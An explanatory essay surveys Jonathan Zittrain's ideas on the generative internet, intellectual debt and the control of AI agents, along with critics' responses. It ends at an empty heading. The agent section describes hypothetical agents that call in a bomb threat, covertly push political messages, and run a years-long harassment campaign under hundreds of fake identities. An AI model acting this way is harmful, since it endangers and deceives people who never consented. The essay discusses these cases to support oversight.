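# Jonathan Zittrain: from the open "generative internet" to warnings about AI agents

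## What Zittrain meant by the generative internet, and what he feared for it

Jonathan Zittrain is a professor of law at Harvard and a co-founder of its Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He is best known for three works. In his 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It*, he defended a network and computers that anyone could build on without permission. In 2019 he wrote about "intellectual debt", the drawbacks of relying on machine-learning answers that nobody can explain. In a July 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, he called for control of AI agents, systems that turn a general goal into steps and carry them out with little supervision.

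The book's central term is "generativity", which predates "generative AI" and is unrelated to it. Zittrain developed the idea in a Harvard Law Review article, *The Generative Internet* (2006), and refined it for the book. The fourth chapter, *The Generative Pattern* (2008), available online at Yupnet, defines it as the "capacity to produce unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences". The article names four factors that raise or lower this capacity, and the book adds a fifth.

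- Leverage is the effort a technology saves. A PC operating system has a lot of it, because it takes over chores, such as talking to the printer, that every programmer would otherwise have to code.
- Adaptability covers both the range of uses a thing has as it stands and the ease of modifying it for others. Paper made for writing also wraps fish. A plowshare is good for planting and for little else.
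- Ease of mastery is the skill people need to adopt and adapt the technology. Small children manage paper, and hardly anyone can safely modify an airplane.
- Accessibility is how readily people can obtain the technology, along with the tools and information for changing it. Price, regulation and secrecy all reduce it.
- Transferability, the 2008 addition, is how easily one person's change reaches other people, especially non-experts. A hobbyist who wires a new gadget from an electronics kit cannot send it to other owners of the kit, who would have to rewire theirs by hand. A programmer can put a new program on millions of PCs in moments.

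An ordinary PC does well on all five. Zittrain distinguished generative systems from open-source ones. He counted Windows as generative because anyone may write a program for it, even though Microsoft keeps the source code to itself. The TiVo television recorder ran on Linux, which is free software, but he counted it as non-generative because it accepted only code that TiVo had chosen.

The first iPhone, released in 2007, was a capable computer, but its owners could not add programs to it. In the book's *Introduction* (Yupnet, 2008), Zittrain called it "sterile" and contrasted it with the Apple II of 1977, another Steve Jobs product. Apple had so little idea what people would do with the Apple II that it noticed sales soaring before it knew that VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, was on the market. In terms of the five factors, the iPhone failed on accessibility because outsiders had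 no sanctioned way to program it.

In July 2008, a few months after the book appeared, Apple opened its App Store. Zittrain had mentioned the promised developer kit in a parenthesis. The phone now scores well on the five factors, since Apple supplies programming tools and a beginner can install a stranger's program with a tap. But it doesn't meet the "unfiltered" part of the definition, because Apple reviews each program and can withdraw it later. Zittrain called this middle condition "contingently generative", but the book's contrast of hero and villain left little room for it. In *Dr. Generative* (2010), the law professors James Grimmelmann and Paul Ohm pointed to the store's three billion downloads and complained that he conflated a maker's power to control a device remotely with a device on which outsiders can create nothing. They were right about that, because the five factors measure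 what outsiders can build, and a phone can do well on them while one company decides which programs stay.

Other reviewers saw a deeper problem in how Zittrain used the word "generativity". The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study how the internet is run, objected that he treats it sometimes as a property of tools, with a table separating duct tape from Lego, and sometimes as a relation between tools and people. The group argued that generativity is an outcome of politics, economics and history, which engineers cannot design into a system. Ann Bartow (2010), in *A Portrait of the Internet as a Young Man*, likewise found the meaning shifting between "creative", "open" and "free" across more than 500 uses of the word and its relatives. Zittrain had partly conceded the point, since his fourth chapter makes generativity depend on social behavior as well as technical design.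 But he also wanted policymakers to choose whatever harms generativity least, which is hard to judge in advance if generativity appears only in what people later do with a system.

### From openness to lockdown

Zittrain argued that firms write software for demand they can already see, and so miss many new uses. The spreadsheet, for example, seems an obvious replacement for the adding machine only in hindsight. On an open PC, a company could guess at the market, a customer could commission a program, or a hobbyist could write one for fun. The internet was open in the same way. Its core protocol assumes almost nothing about the wires below it or the programs above it, so outsiders could add wireless links or internet telephony without asking permission. Skype started in 2003 with $250,000 of seed money, and two years later eBay bought it for at least $2.5 billion. Zittrain thought the possibility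 of such upstarts kept competitive pressure on the sellers of closed products.

Few of his critics dispute this. David Post, in *The Theory of Generativity*, a sympathetic reply to the 2006 article, lists search engines, blogs, Wikipedia and a dozen other things whose names would have meant nothing fifteen years earlier. The critics disagree with Zittrain about how much openness the result needs, and at which level. Grimmelmann and Ohm note that the Apple II succeeded partly because it took choices away. It came assembled, while many earlier personal computers came as a bag of parts. Fixed circuit boards made computers cheap enough for many more people to tinker with the software. Grimmelmann and Ohm conclude that one should judge the whole ecosystem, across layers, devices and time, and that "generative enough" will do.

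Ethan Zuckerman, a colleague of Zittrain's at the Berkman Center, raised a different doubt when the article came out. Much of the web's creativity happens on servers, Zuckerman wrote, so people with limited devices can still publish text, pictures and video. Zittrain had partly answered this in the 2006 article. Google was then letting outsiders build on its maps but could withdraw permission at any time, so he thought it foolhardy to base anything long-term on them. That answer applies more to people who build software on someone else's service than to people who write and film.

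The same openness lets in malicious code. A PC that runs whatever its owner installs will also run what someone has tricked the owner into installing, no matter who made the operating system. Zittrain cited several measures of the problem. Incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, which logged attacks on internet-connected systems, roughly doubled each year from 1997 to 2003, and in 2004 the center stopped counting. In the fall of 2003, a researcher put a PC online that imitated a mail server left open to strangers. Spammers found it within ten hours, and after 66 hours it had logged attempts to send 229,468 distinct messages to 3,360,181 recipients. The Slammer worm of January 2003 reached 90% of one type of Microsoft server in fifteen minutes. Zittrain worried that such worms had so far been mild because their authors chose to make them mild, and that one destructive author could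 stop payrolls and wipe medical records.

Bartow said she had never seen a scholar of internet law seriously question the danger. People instead questioned the forecast Zittrain drew from it.

He expected consumers to give up openness voluntarily. In a 2005 *Position Statement* he imagined a sudden catastrophe, after which consumers would join publishers and governments in supporting a more controllable internet. The 2006 article also describes a gradual route. Windows asks users whether they really want to run an unknown program. Most have no idea and would like the operating system's maker to decide for them, so the maker starts approving software. Automatic updates then turn the operating system from a product into a service that its maker can alter at any time. Offices, schools and libraries lock their machines first, since the people using them are not the owners. He thought the market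 would not correct the mistake, because buyers could see existing viruses but not the inventions they would miss.

Zittrain feared that this would lead to what he called the tethered appliance. Yupnet's *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the book's fifth chapter, describes a device that is easy to use but hard to tinker with, and that only its vendor can change long after the sale. Unlike a toaster, which stays the same, a tethered recorder can gain or lose a feature overnight.

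Adam Thierer, writing on the Technology Liberation Front blog, thought Zittrain was turning his own taste into a rule for everybody. He argued that only enthusiasts ever enjoyed working with bare machines, and that nothing prevents them from continuing. He also denied that people have to choose between appliances and open networks, since millions love their iPhones and TiVos and use open networks as well. His point about taste is fair as a description of what most people want, but it misses the argument from transferability. Most VisiCalc users never wrote a program, but they benefited from owning a machine that could run a stranger's. Zittrain warned against several futures, including one where enthusiasts keep open machines and everyone else has appliances, since the enthusiasts' inventions would no longer reach the public.

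Post argued that open PCs and closed appliances could coexist, since 400 million open PCs do not become less generative when 500 million locked TiVos join them. That holds if people use the appliances alongside PCs, but Zittrain feared that appliances would replace PCs and shrink the audience for coders' work. The loss would be worst for things like online auctions, which work only when very many people take part. He did not want to get rid of appliances, and in the book he grants that neither model is superior for all purposes and that closed devices do best when they can draw on what open ones produce. The disagreement was largely about how many people would go on using open machines, which nobody could know in 2008.

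A critic at the Cato Institute argued that the iPhone looks closed next to the Apple II but liberating next to the wall telephone of 25 years earlier, and that computing had swung between openness and security before. Tim Wu, another scholar of internet law, agreed that control was coming. But in a review that Bartow quotes at length, he predicted that demand for safe appliances would matter less than the economics of the media and communications industries, which had long drifted toward central control.

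The last step extends control from the vendor to anyone who can pressure the vendor. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, DirecTV sent a satellite signal that destroyed the cards in hacked receivers. In August 2006 a federal court in Marshall, Texas, which had found that the satellite company EchoStar infringed TiVo's patents, ordered it to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing boxes already in customers' homes. The order was on hold pending appeal when the book went to press, but Zittrain saw that courts could now have tethered devices disabled remotely, though they would never have sent officers from house to house to collect video recorders. Governments could go further and tell operating-system makers to block particular programs within their borders.

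He also cited North Korea, where radios tune only to official stations. The Internet Governance Project replied that those radios exist because of the dictatorship, and that no feature of the device would free their owners. That argument is right about North Korea but applies less well to the Texas case, where a court under the rule of law chose a remedy because the device made it easy to carry out.

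### The limits he wanted

Zittrain still accepted some control of the internet. In the 2006 article, he told the internet's defenders that drawing a bright line against nearly all new regulability was "no longer tenable", and that a network open to any dangerous program at the click of a mouse did not suit ordinary consumers. He mainly criticized the end-to-end principle, which holds that a network should carry data without inspecting it and leave everything else to the machines at its edges. Many of his colleagues had made this principle a political cause. Zittrain argued that freedom in the middle of the network means nothing to someone whose own machine is locked down, and that if the network refuses to stop viruses, frightened people will buy locked-down machines. In the article's summary, he wrote that some of his proposals were "bound to be unpopular" with advocates of uncompromising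 neutrality.

Instead of strict neutrality, Zittrain proposed a "generativity principle," under which changes to the combined system of PCs and network should be made where they least harm its generative possibilities. According to Barbara van Schewick's *Do we need a new generativity principle?* (2010), the principle was meant to address the security problem and prevent widespread lockdown of PCs.

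- Internet providers might screen out viruses at their gateways, which he thought better in the medium term than PCs that depend on constant updates from their makers.
- A PC could have a switch between a "red" mode that runs anything and a "green" mode, with a separate operating system and separate data, that runs only vetted software. The 2008 book builds the same division from two virtual machines on one computer.
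- A dashboard could show how many other computers run a given program, and whether their owners are more or less satisfied than other people. A program that nobody had last week and everybody has today would be a reason to wait.
- A public-interest body could label code, so that the labeling would not fall to Microsoft or a security firm.
- Engineers could make it easier to identify internet users, with legal safeguards so that this happens only for good cause. If victims can pursue the wrongdoer, there is less pressure on intermediaries to police everyone.
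- Legal responsibility could rise with control. A company that decides what runs on its device should answer for the device's failures, as TiVo did, and a company that leaves its platform open should answer for less.

In the book's introduction, Zittrain proposes "wisely developed and implemented locks", with the keys held by groups that share norms and a public purpose.

Grimmelmann and Ohm wrote that Zittrain never quite admits that his own solutions would sacrifice some generativity. That may be a fair criticism of the book, but in the article he acknowledges that virus screening by providers could lead to other filtering, and that employers might issue only green PCs and so shrink the audience for anything new. The Internet Governance Project made nearly the opposite complaint, that he hedges every proposal until readers can't tell where it leads. It also thought him too fond of software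 fixes for political conflicts, and too dismissive of the international forums where governments argue about the internet. That objection is stronger, because someone has to appoint the holders of the keys, and Zittrain says little about how to do so.

### What became of the forecast

Devices developed largely as Zittrain predicted. Far more people now own a smartphone than a PC, and every major phone platform is run by a vendor that can update it remotely. Vendors have used their power to change products after selling them. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its customers' Kindle readers over a rights problem. In 2017 Apple removed from its Chinese store the programs that people used to get around censorship, which is almost exactly the country-by-country blocking that the 2006 article describes.

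Zittrain was wrong that outside invention would dry up, at least in the strong form that only Apple would innovate for the iPhone. Huge numbers of outside developers have written apps for it, with Apple's permission. The PC did not close either. Windows and macOS warn about unknown programs but still let owners run them. The great security crisis he expected came as a series of crises, and none had the political effect he predicted. When the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, no government required locked computers in response. Some regulators have pushed the other way. Since 2024, European Union law has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones there.

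On the whole, the outcome looks like Post's coexistence, with appliances making up much the larger part. Wu's account of the cause seems the better one, since the app stores brought their owners commissions and control over developers, which had little to do with viruses. Fear of malfunction also played some part. When Jobs launched the iPhone, he told his audience that they did not want a phone to be like a PC, where a few added programs might stop them from making a call.

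Zittrain later spoke ruefully about openness. In a November 2018 summary of his interview with the Spanish newspaper *El País*, the Berkman Klein Center (2018) reported that he would call any sequel to his 2008 book "Well, we tried it." By 2024 he said he was writing that sequel. The same year he described the internet's founding rule, that anything not explicitly prohibited is permitted, as a good bargain whose drawbacks were now showing. In April 2026 he described the open internet as a historical accident.

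Zittrain had said much the same thing early on, though that last remark can sound like a recantation. In *The End of the Generative Internet* (2009), a column published within a year of the book, he said the book's thesis was that the whole era of open computing since the Apple II was "an anomaly".

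## Intellectual debt: relying on answers nobody can explain

In his work on generativity, Zittrain asked who may change a machine. In July 2019 he turned to machines that even their makers cannot explain, publishing a short essay in The New Yorker, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, and a day later a longer version on Medium, *Intellectual Debt*. The longer version became a 2022 chapter of the same name in a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI.

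The essay and the chapter both open with modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Regulators approved it even though its leaflet states, under "Mechanism of Action", that the way it does so "is unknown". Drug companies have long worked by trial and error. They give a substance to mice and, if the mice improve, move on to trials in people. The explanation can come later. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody convincingly explained how it works until 1995. Surgeons had also been implanting electrodes in the brains of Parkinson's patients for more than twenty years without knowing why it helps.

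Zittrain calls the resulting gap intellectual debt. Like a loan, it is often worth taking on, and he thought only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worried that machine learning would spread this reliance on unexplained answers from medicine to almost everything. A neural network trained on labeled pictures can identify cats, and one trained on medical records can predict which patients are likely to die, but neither provides a theory of what makes something a cat or what causes death.

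Zittrain modeled the term on technical debt, the later problems caused by quick software fixes made without a clear design. He blamed technical debt for a failure at the Royal Bank of Scotland in the summer of 2012, when a routine patch left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments, and one man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't make bail. He also blamed it for the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max 8. Boeing put more powerful engines on an old design, found that they tended to push the nose up, added software to push it down, and relied on pilots to cope if the software was wrong.

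A bank with technical debt at least knows that the debt is its own, and someone once understood the old code. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) considers code that nobody ever understood. Four decades ago, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program is really a theory in its programmers' heads, and that it dies when the team breaks up. When an AI writes the code, there may never have been such a theory. The paper measures this debt as the share of a system's behavior that no current maintainer has a theory of. This is easier to quantify than Zittrain's idea but narrower, because his covers science and public life as well as one organization's software.

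### Why he thought the debt dangerous

Zittrain distinguished this worry from the usual complaints that AI is biased, makes mistakes or serves bad people. In a passage of the essay that the Berkman Klein Center highlighted, he asked what will happen "when A.I. gets it right". The distinction isn't sharp, because much of his argument is about AI going wrong. He argued that a long run of right answers leads people to rely on a system and to dismiss the human judges who might have caught its failures.

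One of his three reasons for concern was that without a theory, nobody can tell when an answer will fail. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image recognizer classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that the recognizer classified it as a rifle from every angle. Google's engineers knew how they had built the system but not how it recognized a given cat, so they couldn't list in advance the pictures that would fool it. People can be fooled too, but in ways that other people can foresee. Zittrain also co-authored a paper in Science on attacks against medical machine learning (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). He noted that someone could trick a system that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant, and might do so to collect an insurance payment.

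Errors can also arise without an attacker. Given enough data, some patterns will match by chance. Maine's divorce rate once tracked margarine consumption almost perfectly, and a system that only looks for correlations has no basis for rejecting the match.

Another reason is that unexplained systems will interact. Zittrain's best example involves two very simple programs. In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab told him that Amazon was listing two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for $1,730,045.91 and about $2.2 million. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen watched the page and worked out the pricing rules, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times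 profnath's. Eisen guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to be the cheapest, while bordeebook didn't have it and needed a margin to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

Each round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $20 book passes $2 million in 49 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. The more expensive copy took ten rounds to rise from $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed, dropping to $134.97. Prices will spiral upward like this whenever the product of the two sellers' factors is greater than one.

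Zittrain gave the percentages correctly in the chapter, though he described the copies as used. On a Lawfare podcast (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*), he rounded them to 99% and 130% and remembered a price of about $2.4 million. That is close to the price Eisen saw on the first day but only a tenth of the peak.

The story shows how two sensible rules can produce absurd results together. It isn't strictly a case of intellectual debt, since each rule was one line of arithmetic and Eisen reconstructed both from outside within days. Zittrain inferred that thousands of learned models, with rules nobody can write down, would interact in stranger ways. He added that this kind of debt builds up between organizations, where no one is responsible for it. That seems right, but a simple price ceiling would have stopped the spiral, and neither seller would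 have needed to understand the other's rule to set one.

Zittrain's last reason, which he called the most profound, was his fear that research itself would drift from understanding to prediction. Companies such as Google and Facebook hold the most useful data and may be content with answers that work, while the academics who would want to supply the theory never see the answers or the tools. Public funding that rewards results pushes universities the same way. He quoted a protein-folding researcher who complained, after a machine-learning system had outdone the field, that large data sets brought much more prestige than concepts. Some people welcomed the change. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) recounts that Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, announced "the end of theory" in 2008 and urged scientists to learn from Google's advertising business.

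### Asbestos and the balance sheet

Zittrain's comparison of AI with asbestos is slightly older than the essay. *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) dates it to a medical conference in Boston on June 18, 2019. He told the audience that AI turns up everywhere, though "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that its bad effects may appear only when it is too late to get it all out. He repeated the comparison in the chapter and on the Lawfare podcast, where he described developers building models into the cinder blocks while the concrete is still being poured.

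Models resemble asbestos in being hidden and costly to remove, but the comparison is weaker for the harm they do. Asbestos fibers are dangerous to anyone who breathes them, while a model does damage only when its answers are wrong or someone exploits it. A vendor can also replace a model on its own servers overnight, much faster than a builder could replace insulation, but the businesses that depend on the model may not notice the change.

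His remedy was a "balance sheet" for intellectual debt, a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers. He thought low-stakes uses, such as a model suggesting peanut butter and banana on a pizza, needed little attention, but he wanted researchers to look for the theory behind health predictions. Under his proposal, the owner of a data set or algorithm that reached a certain level of public use would have to deposit a copy where academics could study it, much as an inventor has to disclose a technique in exchange for a patent.

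Such a record would help people find the asbestos, but it wouldn't necessarily explain how a system reaches its answers. Google's researchers had published the design of their image recognizer and still could not say how it identified a cat.

### Can people manage the debt, or repay it?

Zittrain's own example is medicine, which has taken on intellectual debt for more than a century. Doctors prescribe modafinil safely because companies tested it in trials, regulators reviewed the results, and doctors report side effects. A critic could say that AI needs the same testing and monitoring, and that explanations are optional. *Technology Ethics in Action* acknowledges that medicine accepts intellectual debt, but notes that it does so under heavy restrictions and warns that distrust alone won't produce such restrictions in other fields. In 2019 hardly anyone needed permission to put a model into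 a product.

Zittrain's other answer is that there are too many possible drug combinations to test. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty make 190 pairs and over a million combinations. Doctors therefore discover many bad interactions only after the drugs are on sale. Models that feed each other data pose the same problem, but with no equivalent of a prescriber who knows what else the patient takes. This is his strongest point against relying on trials alone, although most combinations will never occur and monitoring can focus on those that do.

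Some answers are also easy to check one at a time. AlphaFold, the system that unsettled the protein-folding researcher, attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure, and a laboratory can test the prediction by experiment. Biologists use AlphaFold widely without a full theory of how proteins fold. A prediction that a patient will die within a year is much harder to check in time to be useful. So the need for a theory depends heavily on how quickly and easily people can detect a wrong answer.

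Open Casebook's *Intellectual Debt*, a set of course readings, lists the New Yorker essay alongside two slightly older articles that take opposite sides on unexplained models. The investor Vijay Pande argued in 2018 that a doctor's judgment has always been a black box too. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should replace black boxes with models simple enough to understand when making high-stakes decisions, and she thought these models were often just as accurate. Her advice suits tables of medical or criminal records better than photographs or language.

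For large models, explanations would have to come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside them. Zittrain gave explainable systems one sentence in the chapter, calling them "rare exceptions", but there has been progress since. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard method of carrying the one. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

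That reduces the debt only a little, and Anthropic has released many newer models since. The addition example also shows a problem that Zittrain did not foresee in 2019, when he wrote that such systems only give answers. Today's chatbots readily explain themselves, and the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Some of the debt may be permanent. Zittrain took seriously the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that parts of nature can be predicted but not explained by any theory a person could understand.

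### Proofs that a computer can check and people cannot follow

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He made it with Claude, the company's model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that there is no paper for people to read. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

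Zittrain's chapter does not discuss proofs, and calling them intellectual debt extends his concept beyond his own use of it. The case is still useful because it separates not knowing why an answer is right from not knowing when it will fail, which he ran together. A proved theorem does not fail on unusual inputs, and using two proved theorems together does not cause a price spiral. The checking can still go wrong, and Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets four tests for interpreting it. The theorem as written in Lean has to mean what mathematicians mean by it, the code has to compile, its conclusion has to be that theorem, and it must not exploit a bug in Lean itself. Experts can settle all four without knowing why the theorem is true.

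In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) anticipated a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. He describes five stages in the life of a result: someone finds a proof, it is checked, it is written up clearly, other mathematicians absorb it, and it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has sped up the first two stages, so results accumulate faster than mathematicians can take them through the rest. Tao thinks the last stage is the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after people have digested the theory, and AI tools learned from the textbooks that came out of that work. If he is right, unexplained proofs have a practical drawback even when they are all correct.

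The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further. They hold that a proof should let a mathematician see for herself that a theorem is true, without taking anyone's word for it. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the Lean check, so she doesn't have to trust Anthropic, but she still has to trust the checker. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object mainly to volume. In October OpenAI had released 722 AI-written manuscripts at once, which they called "industrial pollution" of a field that depends on scarce human attention. That complaint fits the 722 manuscripts better than the Riemann proof, which will get all the attention it needs. Explaining how aspirin works took 98 years, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expects the Riemann proof to stand but distilling its ideas to take years.

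STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, which creates a small version of the balance sheet of intellectual debt that Zittrain wanted. They must also send a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

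A well-rehearsed author could probably talk for twenty minutes about a proof he only half understands. With 1,665 submissions on the public list, about twice the number in each of the previous two years, many of the videos may also go unwatched. The rule applies only to people who want a place at the conference. Alpöge just posted his code, and according to Landymore he later wrote that he couldn't have produced anything readable anyway.

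## Why AI agents alarmed him

When Zittrain wrote about intellectual debt in 2019, he had in mind systems that gave answers nobody understood but left people to act on them. By 2024 developers were connecting language models to shops, mailboxes and markets so that the models could act themselves. He responded with an essay in The Atlantic on July 2, 2024, *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, and explained his reasons at greater length in the Lawfare interview that October.

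The essay opens with the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off US share prices. According to the regulators' joint report, a fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended only on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on net. A five-second halt in futures trading stopped the slide, and prices soon recovered. In the interview, Zittrain granted that the post-mortems are "somewhat equivocal" about the cause. He argued that people design such programs for a market that stays as it is, and then other people's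 programs change it.

The essay's other examples are mostly imagined. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe several before disagreeing with Zittrain. In one, a student asks an agent for help coping with a boring class, and the agent calls in a bomb threat. In another, an agent joins a video game and its fan forums to slip in a political message.

### An agent as three dials

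In the interview, Zittrain described three dials numbered from 0 to 11 and said that the higher they are set, the more of an agent the system is.

- Latitude is how far the system chooses its own means to a general goal. Zittrain's word for this was "autono-mish", because it is never simply on or off.
- Reach is how far its output takes effect outside the chat window. A chatbot types back, while an agent orders the pizza or places the trade. He was shocked by how casually OpenAI had crossed that line with plug-ins for ChatGPT.
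- Persistence is how long it keeps running once its owner has stopped paying attention. Most online services need regular payments, which create a natural checkpoint and a trail back to the customer. But someone could also buy ten years of computing in advance and walk away.

Air Canada's chatbot scores low on all three. In 2022 it told a customer that he could get a discount, which the airline then refused to give. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay him a little over C$800 and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Zittrain used an airline's website assistant as his example of the harmless stage, when "it's still just chatting". Air Canada's chatbot had only answered a question, but this cost the airline money because the law treated the answer as the company's own. A system's reach therefore depends on what other people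 do with its output as well as on its technical connections. The case also had an obvious defendant, which Zittrain feared would be missing in cases involving many agents.

The trading programs of 2010 had great reach but almost no latitude, because their owners had fixed the rules in advance. They ran unattended, but their owners could switch them off. Zittrain's leading example is therefore barely an agent by his own definition. It still shows that reach alone can cause serious damage when many programs share a market, as the case of the two Amazon booksellers had shown on a smaller scale. Latitude makes this worse because nobody can list beforehand what each program might do.

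In the interview, he gave an example he called a curse, in which all three dials are high. Someone with a grudge pays $500 for a bot that will make a named person miserable wherever that person appears online. The bot joins whatever social network or dating service the victim joins and poses as hundreds of people. By the time anyone investigates, the buyer may have forgotten the grudge. Spread over ten years, $500 is about 14 cents a day. In July 2024, OpenAI charged 60 cents per million tokens for text generated by its cheap GPT-4o mini model, so 14 cents would have bought more than 100,000 words of abuse a day. Keeping the accounts open would be harder, since most sites ban users who behave like this.

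### Why he wanted to act early

The dangers that worried Zittrain could come from a large number of fairly ordinary systems, each doing a small errand for someone, without any superintelligence. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 thought experiment, in which a machine far more capable than people is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to make more of them. But when his interviewer, Kevin Frazier, remarked that regulators could find plenty to worry about without going that far, Zittrain agreed.

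Zittrain thought AI agents could go wrong in two ways without anyone meaning harm. An agent might pick a means that its goal does not justify, or it might act in a way that made sense in the world its makers expected but works badly among many other agents. He also worried about deliberate misuse, because many terrible acts used to require help from an expert, who might ask why someone wanted to know.

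Zittrain thought that asking the user's permission before each risky step would help only a little, because people who want to see a hamster dance on their screen will click yes to whatever the program requests. He had said much the same about the warnings in Windows in 2006.

His first argument for early rules is that the person who launches an agent may suffer none of the harm it causes, because, as with intellectual debt, the trouble arises between organizations. After the flash crash, he said, people may well have learned the lesson, but nobody "owned putting the lesson into practice". Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, make a similar argument about scale. Human agents also act on incomplete information and sometimes against their clients' interests, but software would do so across millions of deployments. They want a new layer of the internet's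 architecture to address this problem.

Zittrain also complained that nobody keeps an inventory of where models are running, who set them up and for what purpose. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), recommended on the Lawfare page, points out that regulators cannot hold a malicious user accountable without a way to identify that user.

Zittrain compared abandoned agents to space junk, which multiplies because each collision produces fragments that can cause more collisions. Nobody is responsible for cleaning it up, though the US military did at least start tracking the larger pieces. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike a dead satellite, needs electricity and space on a server, and the server's owner can turn it off. Zittrain would reply that the server may be very hard to find if someone has deliberately hidden it.

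Finally, he said that new technologies seem to have two phases, one when it is too early to tell and one when it is too late to do anything. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Zittrain preferred to err on the early side because models, like asbestos, are much harder to find later than to mark at the start. He cited the internet as evidence, since its designers had expected a small community of professionals and its protocols changed little when everybody else arrived.

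### What his critics dispute

The same dilemma can also be a reason to wait, since early rule-makers do not yet know what they are regulating. CSET's *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report by a Georgetown University research center that Zittrain recommended, says it is "far from clear how AI agents will develop" and suggests starting with better measurement. The ChatGPT plug-ins that had shocked him already went by another name when he gave the interview, so a rule written around them would soon have been outdated.

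Early rules could also favor large companies, which can afford to comply. Zittrain expected labels to catch on most easily if a few consumer platforms supplied most agents, and he thought an unlabeled homemade agent would and should attract suspicion. That is an awkward position for someone known for defending hobbyists. Still, the risk of favoring large companies is more a reason to keep the rules light than to have none.

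Lawyers have questioned whether agents need special rules. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, endorses the view of Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard American restatement of agency law. DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool that a developer makes and a user deploys, so its ability to work alone makes no legal difference. In the summer of 2026, a US appeals court reasoned similarly about the federal hacking law. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, explains that under the ruling a person, never the agent, does the "accessing", and that the difficulty is working out which person. This approach settles whether anyone is liable but doesn't help a victim who cannot find out whose agent it was.

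Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech, wrote the most direct reply to the essay. Zittrain wrote that agents' ability to take and carry out orders for goods "should give us pause". They answer that buying anything online requires the seller's cooperation. Even if a user tells an agent to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 each, the shop uses its software to accept or reject the order. Merchants have spent decades learning to trade with distant strangers and to limit bots, and Americans now buy more than $1 trillion of goods online a year. Desai and Riedl conclude that sellers' interfaces will restrain agents more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit restrains a human employee.

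Desai and Riedl are persuasive about shopping, but Zittrain's view of it is closer to theirs than they suggest. They credit him with the remark that ordering from Domino's through an agent could have severe consequences, but in the transcript Frazier says it. In Zittrain's own thousand-pizza example, the pizzeria asks who is placing the order, which is the kind of check they describe. But a bomb threat or a harassment campaign can happen without a seller to make that check. Desai and Riedl rely there on value alignment, which means training a model to act as people would want even when their instructions are incomplete. They acknowledge that this gets harder as the setting becomes less predictable.

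Other critics think Zittrain asks too little. In February 2025 Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argued that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over, and that developers should not build systems that write and run their own code without constraints. They would cap the latitude dial, while Zittrain would let people build such agents and make sure that others could recognize and stop them.

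### What happened in 2026

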